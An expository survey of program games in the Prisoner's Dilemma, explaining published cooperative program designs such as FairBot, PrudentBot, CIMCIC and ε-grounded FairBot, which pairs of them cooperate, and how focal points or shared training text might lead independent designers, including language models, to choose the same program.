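# Published designs and shared training text as guides to choosing cooperative programs

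## Programs that read each other, and the problem of choosing one

In a program game, also called an open-source game or program meta-game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other program's code and then chooses a move for its owner. Game theorists study these games because access to the other side's code makes cooperation possible where players who choose moves directly would betray each other.

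Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, had in mind the software agents of the early commercial internet, such as the proxies that bid for users in eBay auctions. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open some of their disk space to the public. Each would most like only the other to share, but both prefer mutual sharing to none. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, add as examples smart contracts and AI systems that act on written prompts, where the prompt is the program.

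### The dilemma and the game built on it

The disk-space problem is an instance of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's move. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
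|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 gets more by defecting whatever player 2 does: 4 instead of 3 if player 2 cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if player 2 defects. The same is true for player 2, so both defect and get 1, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing their own move alone.

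The players now submit programs, p1 and p2. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs a move. Player i then receives the table's payoff for those two moves, u_i(p1(p2), p2(p1)). A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither player gains by switching to another program alone. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of moves.

The definition needs two fixes to work. A program that runs forever makes no move, so theorists either allow only programs that halt or treat running forever as a fixed move, such as defection. A program may also need to refer to its own text, so theorists can either give it a copy or write it as a quine, a program that can reproduce its own source code.

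### Cooperate with Copies

The simplest cooperative program takes two lines:

```
if the other program's text is identical to this program's text: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

The program that cooperates only with copies of itself is usually called Cooperate with Copies or CliqueBot. Oesterheld credits it to R. Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988), Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004).

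Suppose both players submit this program, letter for letter. Each copy compares the two texts, finds them equal and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If player 2 switches to any other program, the texts differ and player 1's program defects. Player 2 then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, instead of 3. The same holds for player 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and it yields mutual cooperation in a game played only once. Tennenholtz traces the trick to John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare.

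The programs cooperate only if their texts are identical. Tennenholtz himself writes the program in two ways. His introduction has an informal sketch, `if my-program=the-other-player-program then DO(coop) else DO(defect)`. His formal section has `IF P1 = P2 then DO (1,0); ELSE DO (0,1); STOP;`, where (1,0) means cooperating with probability 1. Both versions express the same idea, but their texts differ. If one developer submitted the sketch and another submitted the formal version (supposing the computer could run both), both programs would defect. Each developer would get 1 instead of 3, although both wanted to cooperate and understood the theory. An extra space or a renamed variable in one program would have the same effect. Oesterheld calls the equilibrium "brittle" for this reason, and Cooper and colleagues imagine the slightly different version coming from someone in another community.

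The mismatched pair is not an equilibrium, since either developer would gain by adopting the other's text. But if both do so at once, they mismatch again. This is a pure coordination problem, in which each developer gets 3 points if the texts match and 1 if they don't, and they have no conflict over which text to use. If N wordings look equally good and each developer picks one at random, they match with probability 1/N, so each expects 1 + 2/N points. That is 2 points with two wordings, 1.2 with ten and 1.02 with a hundred.

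This carries little risk. A developer who submits Cooperate with Copies and meets a stranger's differently worded version of it gets 1 point, the same as a program that always defects would have earned. The developer misses the 2 points that a match would have added. Later designs, FairBot and its variants, respond to how the other program behaves rather than how it is written, so they tolerate differences in wording.

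### Many equilibria, and no rule for choosing

Mutual cooperation is one of a great many program equilibria. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each proved a folk theorem for program games. The name comes from the theory of repeated games, where, as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) recounts, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least a personal minimum. In program games, players can sustain a very similar range of payoffs in a single round.

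In the version Cooper and colleagues state, players can reach a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if those payoffs are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them on average by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random. They are individually rational if each player gets at least their minimax value, which is the most a player can get in reply when the others play to minimize that player's payoff. In the table above, this value is 1 for both players, because the harshest move against either player is to defect, and the best reply is to defect too.

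Tennenholtz's proof generalises Cooperate with Copies. For any outcome that meets the two conditions, the players all submit the same program, which contains each player's part in that outcome and the harshest punishment for any player who deviates. Each copy plays its owner's part if all the texts match. If one player's text differs, the other programs punish that player, who then gets at most the minimax value.

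Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. With the payoffs in the table, player 1 expects 1 + 3q − p and player 2 expects 1 + 3p − q. Both expect at least 1 whenever q is at least p/3 and p is at least q/3. So there is an equilibrium in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 1/2, giving them expected payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. This seems unfair to player 1, who still can't gain by switching programs because any other program would be punished and get at most 1.

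Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that every equilibrium in non-random moves carries over from the underlying game to the program game. Two programs that defect no matter what they read are therefore in equilibrium, just as two copies of CliqueBot are. The folk theorem establishes which outcomes the players can sustain but not which one they will reach, which economists call the problem of equilibrium selection. Duclaux and colleagues raise this problem for the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the existence of cooperative equilibria doesn't explain how players come to coordinate on them.

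Two sensible developers would likely aim for the outcome of 3 each, because it treats the players alike and no other outcome is better for both. This probably rules out the lopsided equilibrium with payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5. But infinitely many differently worded programs earn 3 when they meet their own copies. Since their payoffs are the same, two developers who cannot talk need something other than payoffs to choose the same program.

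### Meeting in New York

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling gave a group of respondents a problem of this kind. Each had to meet somebody in New York City, but had not been told where, had no prior understanding with the other person, and could not communicate with them. The other person had the same instructions. Respondents were asked where they would go, and a follow-up question gave the date and asked for the exact minute. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) reports that an absolute majority managed to meet at the information booth in Grand Central Station, and that nearly everyone chose noon. A day has 1,440 minutes, so random guesses would almost never have agreed on the time, let alone the place.

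Noon and Grand Central are salient, meaning they stand out from the other options for reasons that may have nothing to do with the payoffs. (Any other place would have worked just as well if both people had gone there.) A focal point is the option people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to find it salient. The café where you have breakfast every day may be the most salient place in New York to you, but it is useless as an answer unless the stranger would think of it too.

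Salience can guide people even when their interests partly conflict. In one of Schelling's problems, players A and B won money only if they chose the same side of a coin. Matching on heads paid A $3 and B $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Heads was chosen by 16 of the 22 people in A's position and by 15 of the 22 in B's, even though matching on tails would have paid B a dollar more. If everyone had held out for $3, nobody would have won anything. So an unequal equilibrium could also become focal if something drew both players' attention to it.

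Schelling called his sample unscientific, and it was local too. In *Thomas Schelling*, Steelman (2005) asked him about the answers half a century later. Schelling explained that many of the respondents were students at Yale, at a time when most young men and women in New England attended separate colleges. Couples met in New York, and because the trains all ran to Grand Central, they met at the information desk there. When he tried the question on later students, who no longer shared this habit, they almost never gave that answer.

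Schelling allowed for this in the book, writing that prominence depends on the time, the place and the people. Ordinary people who lose each other in a circular area may head for the centre, but in an irregularly shaped area only someone versed in mathematics would expect to find a partner at the centre of gravity. Designers of programs for program games are perhaps more like the mathematicians. They may find a choice obvious because of a small technical literature that most people have never seen.

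He also found that an option has to be unique to be of much use. One of his test maps showed several crossroads but only one house. Eleven respondents went to the house and so found each other, while four went to crossroads, each to a different one. Cooperate with Copies could fail in the same way even if it were the best-known idea in the field, because everyone who writes it out afresh produces a different program. A published text that people copy exactly would be closer to a single option, like the house.

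Publishing a program might be enough to make it focal. Schelling lists precedent among the clues that help people coordinate, along with symmetry, analogy and accident. Myerson goes further in *Focal coordination and language in human evolution*. He argues that people with language can make any equilibrium focal by describing it prominently and recommending that everyone follow it. If the players believe that others will comply, then complying is each player's best response, by the definition of an equilibrium. Myerson adds that language matters particularly for strategies that prescribe different actions under different conditions, because it is hard to draw attention to them any other way. A program that cooperates with some opponents and defects against others is such a strategy. However, Myerson is writing about the evolution of human societies, and his argument shows only that prominent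 description can work. How often it works among people who write programs is an empirical question.

### Human designers and language models

The designer can be a language model instead of a person. A language model is a computer system that produces text, including code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of existing text and code, called a training corpus, and its output reflects the patterns in that corpus. If the corpus contains papers about program games, the model may write programs that resemble those in the papers.

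Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write Python programs that played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could read the opposing program's code. They remark that Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is "heavily represented in training data", and they contrast this game with a second one for which the models would have to devise something new. They did not measure this in a corpus, but their remark shows why one might expect separately developed models to choose the same well-known strategy.

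Publication can make a design focal for human designers only if they know the literature, expect their counterparts to know it, and expect those counterparts to settle on the same design. A famous design can fail the last condition, for instance if several others are equally famous.

Two AI models might write the same program simply because the same papers in their training text shaped both of them, without either one representing what the other would choose. If the programs cooperated, their owners would still get 3 each, but the match would be a coincidence of habits. For the program to be a focal point in Schelling's sense, each model would have to choose it because it expected the other to choose it too. Evidence that models tend to give the same answer is therefore not yet evidence that they can coordinate on one, and neither would be good evidence of what human designers do.

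## The main published designs and how each one works

A program can find out what another program will do by looking for a mathematical proof about the other program's code, or by running that code and observing the result. The designs published since 2014 use one of these methods instead of the text comparison in Cooperate with Copies.

### Proof-based FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, published the first of these designs under the name FairBot. They credit its central result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The program works like this:

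```
search for a proof that the other program cooperates with this program
if a proof exists: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

The proofs start from Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode a program's text as a number, which turns a claim about the program's behaviour into a claim about arithmetic.

CooperateBot cooperates no matter what it reads. A short proof shows this, so FairBot cooperates with it. DefectBot always defects, so no proof exists that it cooperates (as long as the axioms prove only true statements), and FairBot defects. For the same reason, FairBot never cooperates with any program that defects against it. An opponent therefore cannot get the 4 points for defecting against a cooperator and can score at most 3.

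Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, which follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. This is harder to see because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither contains an instruction to go first. Mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation, since both searches could fail.

Löb's theorem applies to any sentence S. If the axioms are enough to prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", then they are enough to prove S itself. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in mathematics. A proof of "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true" would lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself.

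So the axioms usually cannot prove that if a sentence has a proof, it is true. They can prove this for the sentence S, "both FairBots cooperate", because finding a proof of cooperation makes the programs cooperate.

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then "the other program cooperates" has a proof too, whichever program is the other one, because it is part of S.
2. Each program finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates, so S is true.
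3. Steps 1 and 2 use only elementary facts about the two programs' code. The axioms are therefore enough to prove "if S has a proof, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms are enough to prove S.
5. So the proofs exist, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

The two programs don't need to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, and that even their axioms can differ to some extent.

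The proof can be finite, even though it may seem that program 1 must prove that program 2 proves that program 1 proves something, and so on forever. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines how the proof of Löb's theorem avoids this regress with a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Suppose L has a proof. Then the axioms are also enough to prove that L has a proof, since checking a proof is mechanical, and combining the two gives a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. This reasoning shows that if L has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what L states. So L has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

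The outcome depends on whether the program searches for a proof of cooperation or of defection. Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which searches for a proof that the other program will defect and cooperates if it finds none. Despite this seemingly more generous rule, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other if they can search through long enough proofs, because the same argument now produces a proof of defection.

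### Putting a limit on the proof

FairBot as described so far is not quite a program, because no procedure can determine for every statement whether a proof exists, and an unlimited search might never end. Barasz and colleagues sketched a finite version, and Critch developed it in 2016 as FairBot_k. It checks every possible proof of up to k characters and defects if none of them proves that its opponent will cooperate.

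If k is too small, FairBot_k defects even against CooperateBot, because the shortest proof that CooperateBot cooperates doesn't fit within the limit. Two copies with a small k also defect against each other. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two copies cooperate once k is large enough. The proof that they cooperate has to mention k, but even a large number takes few characters to write. For example, 10^100 has only 101 digits. The proof's length grows roughly with the number of digits in k, so it eventually fits within the limit, which grows with k itself.

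The theorem does not give a usable figure for k. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold for a specific proof system as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues do make the theory more rigorous. They fix a concrete set of axioms, rederive the result that two copies cooperate, and check their proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can verify mathematics.

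The program that Critch and colleagues describe is also slow. It goes through all strings of characters in alphabetical order, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100. They respond that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so a program could try the known proof of cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. However, the details of that proof depend on how each program is implemented, and they acknowledge a trade-off between speed and freedom of implementation. Designers who want a fast version would probably have to agree on more details in advance, which they can't do if they are unable to talk.

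People rarely guess that two of these programs cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them at first gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. At later talks to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% expected defection after a few minutes of discussion. These polls were informal, but they suggest that someone who thought of the design independently might discard it as useless. Designers are more likely to choose it if they have already read about the result.

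### PrudentBot

Proof-based FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3 points, although it could have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a real fault. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse, since nobody thinks the host should infect friends in return.

Their remedy, in the same paper, is PrudentBot:

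```
search for a proof that the other program cooperates with this program
search for a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot
if both proofs exist: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and collects the 4 points. Two PrudentBots pass both tests and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues also proved that some test involving a third program is necessary, because among the proof-based programs they study, one that examines only how the opponent treats it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

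PrudentBot's second search needs stronger axioms than its first. For example, FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that no such proof exists. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. The proof therefore has to assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds this assumption as an axiom for the second search only.

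A designer who remembered the general idea of PrudentBot and rebuilt it from memory could easily forget this detail and use plain Peano Arithmetic for both searches. The program would then no longer cooperate with its own copies.

It is unclear how well PrudentBot works when proof length is limited. In 2014 Barasz and colleagues wrote that readers could construct finite versions of all their programs, but in 2022 Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a length-limited PrudentBot as an open problem.

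### CIMCIC

Critch and colleagues introduced CIMCIC in 2022. The letters stand for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation" from the opponent.

```
search for a proof of this statement:
    "if this program cooperates, then the other program cooperates"
if a proof exists: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates. CIMCIC requires a proof only of a weaker statement, that the other program cooperates if CIMCIC does. Any proof that passes FairBot's test therefore also passes CIMCIC's, but some proofs pass only CIMCIC's.

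Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each makes its cooperation conditional on the other's. If they are exact copies, the statement each must prove has the form "if A, then A", which holds for any A. If they are written differently, the argument from Löb's theorem applies again. A proof that both programs cooperate would give each of them the conditional statement it needs, so both would cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

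Like FairBot, CIMCIC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, even though its test is a conditional statement. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a proof that CIMCIC itself defects would satisfy the test and make it cooperate, even with DefectBot. But cooperating would make the proved statement false, so no such proof can exist if the axioms prove only true statements.

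### ε-grounded FairBot

A program could run its opponent's code, with its own code as the input, and copy the resulting move. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) compares this to an instantaneous version of Tit-for-Tat. Running the other program seems much simpler than proving theorems about it, but if both players submit such a program, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and the process never ends. Barasz and colleagues noticed this problem in 2014 and used proofs instead.

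Oesterheld solved it in a 2019 article, *Robust Program Equilibrium*, by adding one line at the start:

```
with probability ε: cooperate and stop
otherwise: run the other program on this program's code and copy its move
```

Suppose two of these programs meet, both with ε = 0.1. Program 1 cooperates immediately with probability 0.1. Otherwise it runs program 2, which cooperates immediately with probability 0.1 or else runs program 1 again, and so on. The chance that the chain goes beyond n calls is 0.9^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is 1/ε, or 10 calls here, and it goes beyond 50 calls about 0.5% of the time.

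The last program in the chain cooperates, because that is the only way for the chain to end. Each earlier program copies the move of the program it ran, back to the one actually playing. The same happens on player 2's side, so both players cooperate with certainty, even though each program has only a 10% chance of cooperating outright.

The random line lets an unconditional defector exploit ε-grounded FairBot some of the time. With probability ε, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates and the defector gets 4. Otherwise, it runs the defector's program, which outputs defection, and defects too, so the defector gets 1. The defector's expected payoff is 4ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε. A player who cooperates gets 3, so defecting is no better than cooperating as long as 1 + 3ε ≤ 3, or ε ≤ 2/3.

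If an opponent randomises, cooperating with probability p, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's expected payoff is 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p. When ε is below 2/3, this payoff increases with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating.

The bound of 2/3 is specific to this payoff table. Critch's 2016 paper uses payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A defector would then expect 1 + 2ε, which exceeds the payoff for mutual cooperation if ε is above 1/2. A program with ε = 0.6 would therefore sustain cooperation under the first table but reward defectors under Critch's.

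A smaller ε gives defectors less but makes the chain of calls longer. At ε = 0.1, a defector expects 1.3 points and the average chain has 10 calls. At ε = 0.01, it expects 1.03 points and the average is 100 calls. Under Oesterheld's result, the two players can use different values of ε, each from 0 to 2/3, provided at least one is above zero.

Proof-based FairBot never cooperates with a defector, whereas ε-grounded FairBot, which uses simulation, occasionally does. But Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, while a simulator only has to run the network. ε-grounded FairBot is also short enough to write in an afternoon, and Oesterheld had a working version in a dialect of Lisp by 2018.

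### Simulation with more than two players

The simple simulator breaks down with three players. Each program stops immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs two others, so each call produces 2 − 2ε new calls on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8 new calls, and the tenth generation averages more than 350. By the standard formula for branching processes, the computation has only a one in nine chance of finishing.

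A program could instead pick one opponent at random and run only that opponent's program. This works in some games, but Cooper and colleagues give a three-player game in which it fails. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3 points, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can move 3 points from either of them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6.

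To sustain this outcome, player 1 must punish the right player. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program and sees it defect. Player 2's program may have defected unprovoked, or it may have run player 3's program, seen it defect and defected in response. Player 1 cannot tell which happened because it has looked at only one opponent.

Cooper and colleagues fix both problems by controlling how deep the simulations go. In the first version of their design, all the programs can read the same sequence of random numbers.

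1. The program counts how many numbers in the sequence come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is zero, it chooses a move straight away.
3. Otherwise it runs all the players' programs, including its own, on shortened copies of the sequence. Each of these runs therefore has a smaller T.
4. It collects the moves from all the simulated rounds into a history and uses a fixed rule to choose its own move from that history.

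The simulations go at most T levels deep, so they end with probability 1. The program also receives every player's moves over several rounds, so it can work out who defected first. In effect, it simulates a repeated game before making its one real move. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this type can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the minimax value.

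They also give a version for players who have no shared random numbers. It still sustains cooperation in the three-player example, but it cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem. They prove that no simulation-based program in the broad class they consider can do so without shared randomness.

Kovarik and colleagues study a related arrangement in which a separate device simulates both players' agents together and shows them the result before they choose. The simulated agents can use the same device, which refuses each request with a small probability, say 1%, so that the nesting stops. An agent cannot tell whether it is in a simulation or in the real game, which gives it a reason to cooperate. The arrangement is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. However, someone has to build the device and both players have to use it, so a designer cannot adopt this arrangement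 just by submitting a program.

### The names of the designs

A design can only guide independent designers if they recognise it as the same design. The names in the literature don't make this easy.

| What the program does | First published | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with an identical text | R. Preston McAfee, 1984 | Cooperate with Copies, CliqueBot, IsMeBot |
| Searches for a proof that the other cooperates, with no limit | Barasz and colleagues, 2014 | FairBot, Löbian FairBot, DUPOC |
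| Does the same with a limit on proof length | Critch, 2016 | FairBot_k, DUPOC(k), DupocBot(k) |
| Also requires defection against DefectBot | Barasz and colleagues, 2014 | PrudentBot |
| Searches for a proof that its cooperation implies the other's | Critch and colleagues, 2022 | CIMCIC |
| Cooperates with probability ε, otherwise simulates and copies | Oesterheld, 2019 | ε-grounded FairBot, εGFB |
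| Simulates several players over several rounds | Cooper and colleagues, 2024 | Correlated or uncorrelated εGroundedπBot |

"FairBot" is the most ambiguous name. It can refer to a proof search with no limit, which no computer can carry out in full, to one limited to k characters, or to a simulator that uses no proofs. Critch's 2016 paper itself gives two definitions of FairBot_k, and in the later one the limit also grows with the length of the opponent's code. A designer told that FairBot is the obvious choice would still have to decide which program that means.

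The proof-based program is also called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Oesterheld attributes this name to Critch's 2019 journal article and adopted it to avoid confusion with ε-grounded FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) and Levine's 2026 survey still use the name FairBot for the proof-based program, while Duclaux and colleagues (2026) use DupocBot. A reader who knows only one name might not realise that the other refers to the same idea.

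Sources also differ on who to credit for PrudentBot. Oesterheld attributes it to Barasz and colleagues, while Critch and colleagues attribute it to LaVictoire and others. The two citations are to versions of the same 2014 work that list the authors in a different order.

The names DUPOC and CUPOD differ only in that the first and last letters are swapped. A designer who confused them and submitted CUPOD instead of DUPOC would be submitting a program that defects against its own copies.

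## Which pairs of designs cooperate, and when an exact match is needed

Two designers who cannot talk need a focal point only if choosing different programs would leave them worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, several of the published designs cooperate with one another, so two designers who choose different designs from this group can still get 3 points each. A focal point matters more when a program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, or when there are several ways to cooperate and the players disagree about which is best.

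### Four designs that cooperate in every pairing

Oesterheld asked whether designs that cooperate with their own copies also cooperate with each other. He proved that proof-based FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with each other, as long as ε is above zero and at most 2/3, and PrudentBot's second test is relaxed slightly. Barasz and colleagues had already shown this for FairBot and PrudentBot, and Critch and colleagues had shown it for FairBot and CIMCIC.

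The least obvious pairing is proof-based FairBot with ε-grounded FairBot, because the first searches for proofs and the second runs code. Let S be the sentence "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with proof-based FairBot".

1. Suppose S has a proof. Proof-based FairBot is searching for exactly this proof, so it finds it and cooperates.
2. If proof-based FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot. It either cooperates outright or runs proof-based FairBot and copies its move, and both routes lead to cooperation.
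3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from the two programs' code. The axioms are therefore enough to prove "if S has a proof, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms are enough to prove S.
5. Proof-based FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so by step 2 ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too.

The axioms are about whole numbers and don't include probability, so Oesterheld treats ε-grounded FairBot as an ordinary program that reads a list of random bits. With ε = 1/8, for example, it cooperates outright if the first three bits are all 0, and otherwise runs the other program. The proof only has to check these two cases.

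CIMCIC and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. To cooperate, CIMCIC needs a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. This follows directly from ε-grounded FairBot's code, so the argument doesn't need Löb's theorem.

These mixed pairs are also program equilibria. Against any of the four designs, an opponent can get at most 3 points on average, and cooperating achieves this, so neither player can gain by switching to another program.

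The table shows which pairs cooperate when there is no limit on proof length. θ is the probability of defection against DefectBot that PrudentBot requires of its opponent.

| | Cooperate with Copies | Proof-based FairBot | CIMCIC | PrudentBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate with Copies** | Only if the texts are identical | No | No | No | No |
| **Proof-based FairBot** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
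| **CIMCIC** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **PrudentBot** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If θ is at most 1 − ε |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | No | Yes | Yes | If θ is at most 1 − ε | Yes |

Two designers who each picked any of these four designs, with suitable values of θ and ε, would always get 3 points each, so each only has to guess that the other will choose one of the four. If they instead picked at random from four incompatible programs, they would match a quarter of the time and expect 1.5 points each.

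### Programs that accept only their own text

Cooperate with Copies is incompatible with all four. It compares texts, finds a difference and defects. The proof-based programs find no proof that it cooperates, so they defect too, and each player gets 1.

ε-grounded FairBot does slightly worse, because it still cooperates outright with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, it expects 0.9 points against Cooperate with Copies, which expects 1.3. Oesterheld explains the compatibility of the other designs by noting that playing against ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy. But Cooperate with Copies requires a literal copy, and one that merely behaves the same way isn't enough.

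Designers in the Prisoner's Dilemma still have to guess whether the other player will submit an exact-match program or one of the four tolerant designs. A designer who expects a particular published text of Cooperate with Copies should submit that text, because FairBot would earn only 1 against it. If there is no specific text to copy, a tolerant design is the better choice, because it can cooperate with many programs its author has never seen.

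### Numbers that have to fit

PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot. ε-grounded FairBot sometimes fails this test because with probability ε it cooperates regardless of the opponent. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot therefore relaxes the test, requiring a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.95. ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 0.9, which falls short of 0.95, so PrudentBot defects. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies the defection. The expected payoffs are:

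- PrudentBot: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3
- ε-grounded FairBot: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Both would have received 3 if θ had been 0.9 or lower, or if ε had been 0.05 or lower. Neither designer made an obvious mistake. An ε of 0.1 is well below the limit of 2/3, and demanding 95% certainty sounds reasonable for a program meant to be prudent.

The PrudentBot that Barasz and colleagues published in 2014 has no θ. Its test amounts to setting θ to 1, so it defects against ε-grounded FairBot for every ε above zero. A designer who copied this version would not get the compatibility that Oesterheld proved for the relaxed one. Designers who know both designs but choose θ and ε independently would do best to keep both numbers low.

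In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), each program receives only a number indicating how different the two programs are. In one example, each player chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the number it receives is no larger than that threshold. This number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, the perceived difference never exceeds the threshold, so both cooperate and get 3 under the usual payoffs. If player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 chooses 0.9, their thresholds differ by 0.1. Player 1's program cooperates with probability 0.9 and player 2's with probability 0.8, so their expected payoffs are 2.5 and 2.9.

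In this example, players cooperate in equilibrium only if their thresholds are exactly equal. Any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. But only a threshold of 1 gives both players the full 3 points, so they have a good reason to choose it and don't need a precedent to find it. A player who misses it slightly loses little.

### Limits on proof length

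Oesterheld's theorem mostly leaves out the fact that real programs must eventually stop searching for proofs. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that search only for proofs up to the same length k. Proof-based FairBot and CIMCIC still cooperate with each other when k is large enough, but PrudentBot is less certain to cooperate.

A length-limited PrudentBot exists as a program, but whether it cooperates with FairBot, CIMCIC or its own copies depends on an open problem in logic. When it meets FairBot, its second test requires a proof that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot, and that proof might need more than the limit of k symbols. If the proof fits within the limit, PrudentBot cooperates in all three pairings. If it doesn't, both programs defect in all three.

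Duclaux and colleagues also settle what happens when proof-based FairBot meets CUPOD, the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues had left this question open. The answer comes from a symmetry between the two programs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in either program's code produces the other program. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, the swap also turns every proof into a valid proof of the same length, so each search succeeds or fails as before.

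Applying the swap to both programs in a match between FairBot and CUPOD exchanges their seats and reverses the move in each seat. The pair of programs is still the same, so CUPOD's move must be the opposite of FairBot's. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot must defect and get 4, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

This holds for every k. CUPOD and FairBot don't cooperate, even though they come from the same literature, both search for proofs, and CUPOD may look like a more generous variant of FairBot. Designs can therefore be well known and technically similar without being compatible.

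### Cooperation without a common program

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated how a population of programs changes when the successful ones spread. The eight programs included CooperateBot, DefectBot, proof-based FairBot, CUPOD and TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. Programs met at random, and a program's share of the population grew when it earned more than the population average.

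All 1,000 simulated populations, each with a different random starting mixture, ended in full cooperation. They reached it with different combinations of programs:

| Programs left at the end | Number of populations |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, FairBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| FairBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| FairBot alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and FairBot | 7 |

These three programs all cooperate with each other, so once they are the only ones left, they all earn the same and nothing pushes the population towards any one of them. FairBot survived in every population, and its final share ranged from about 15% to 100%.

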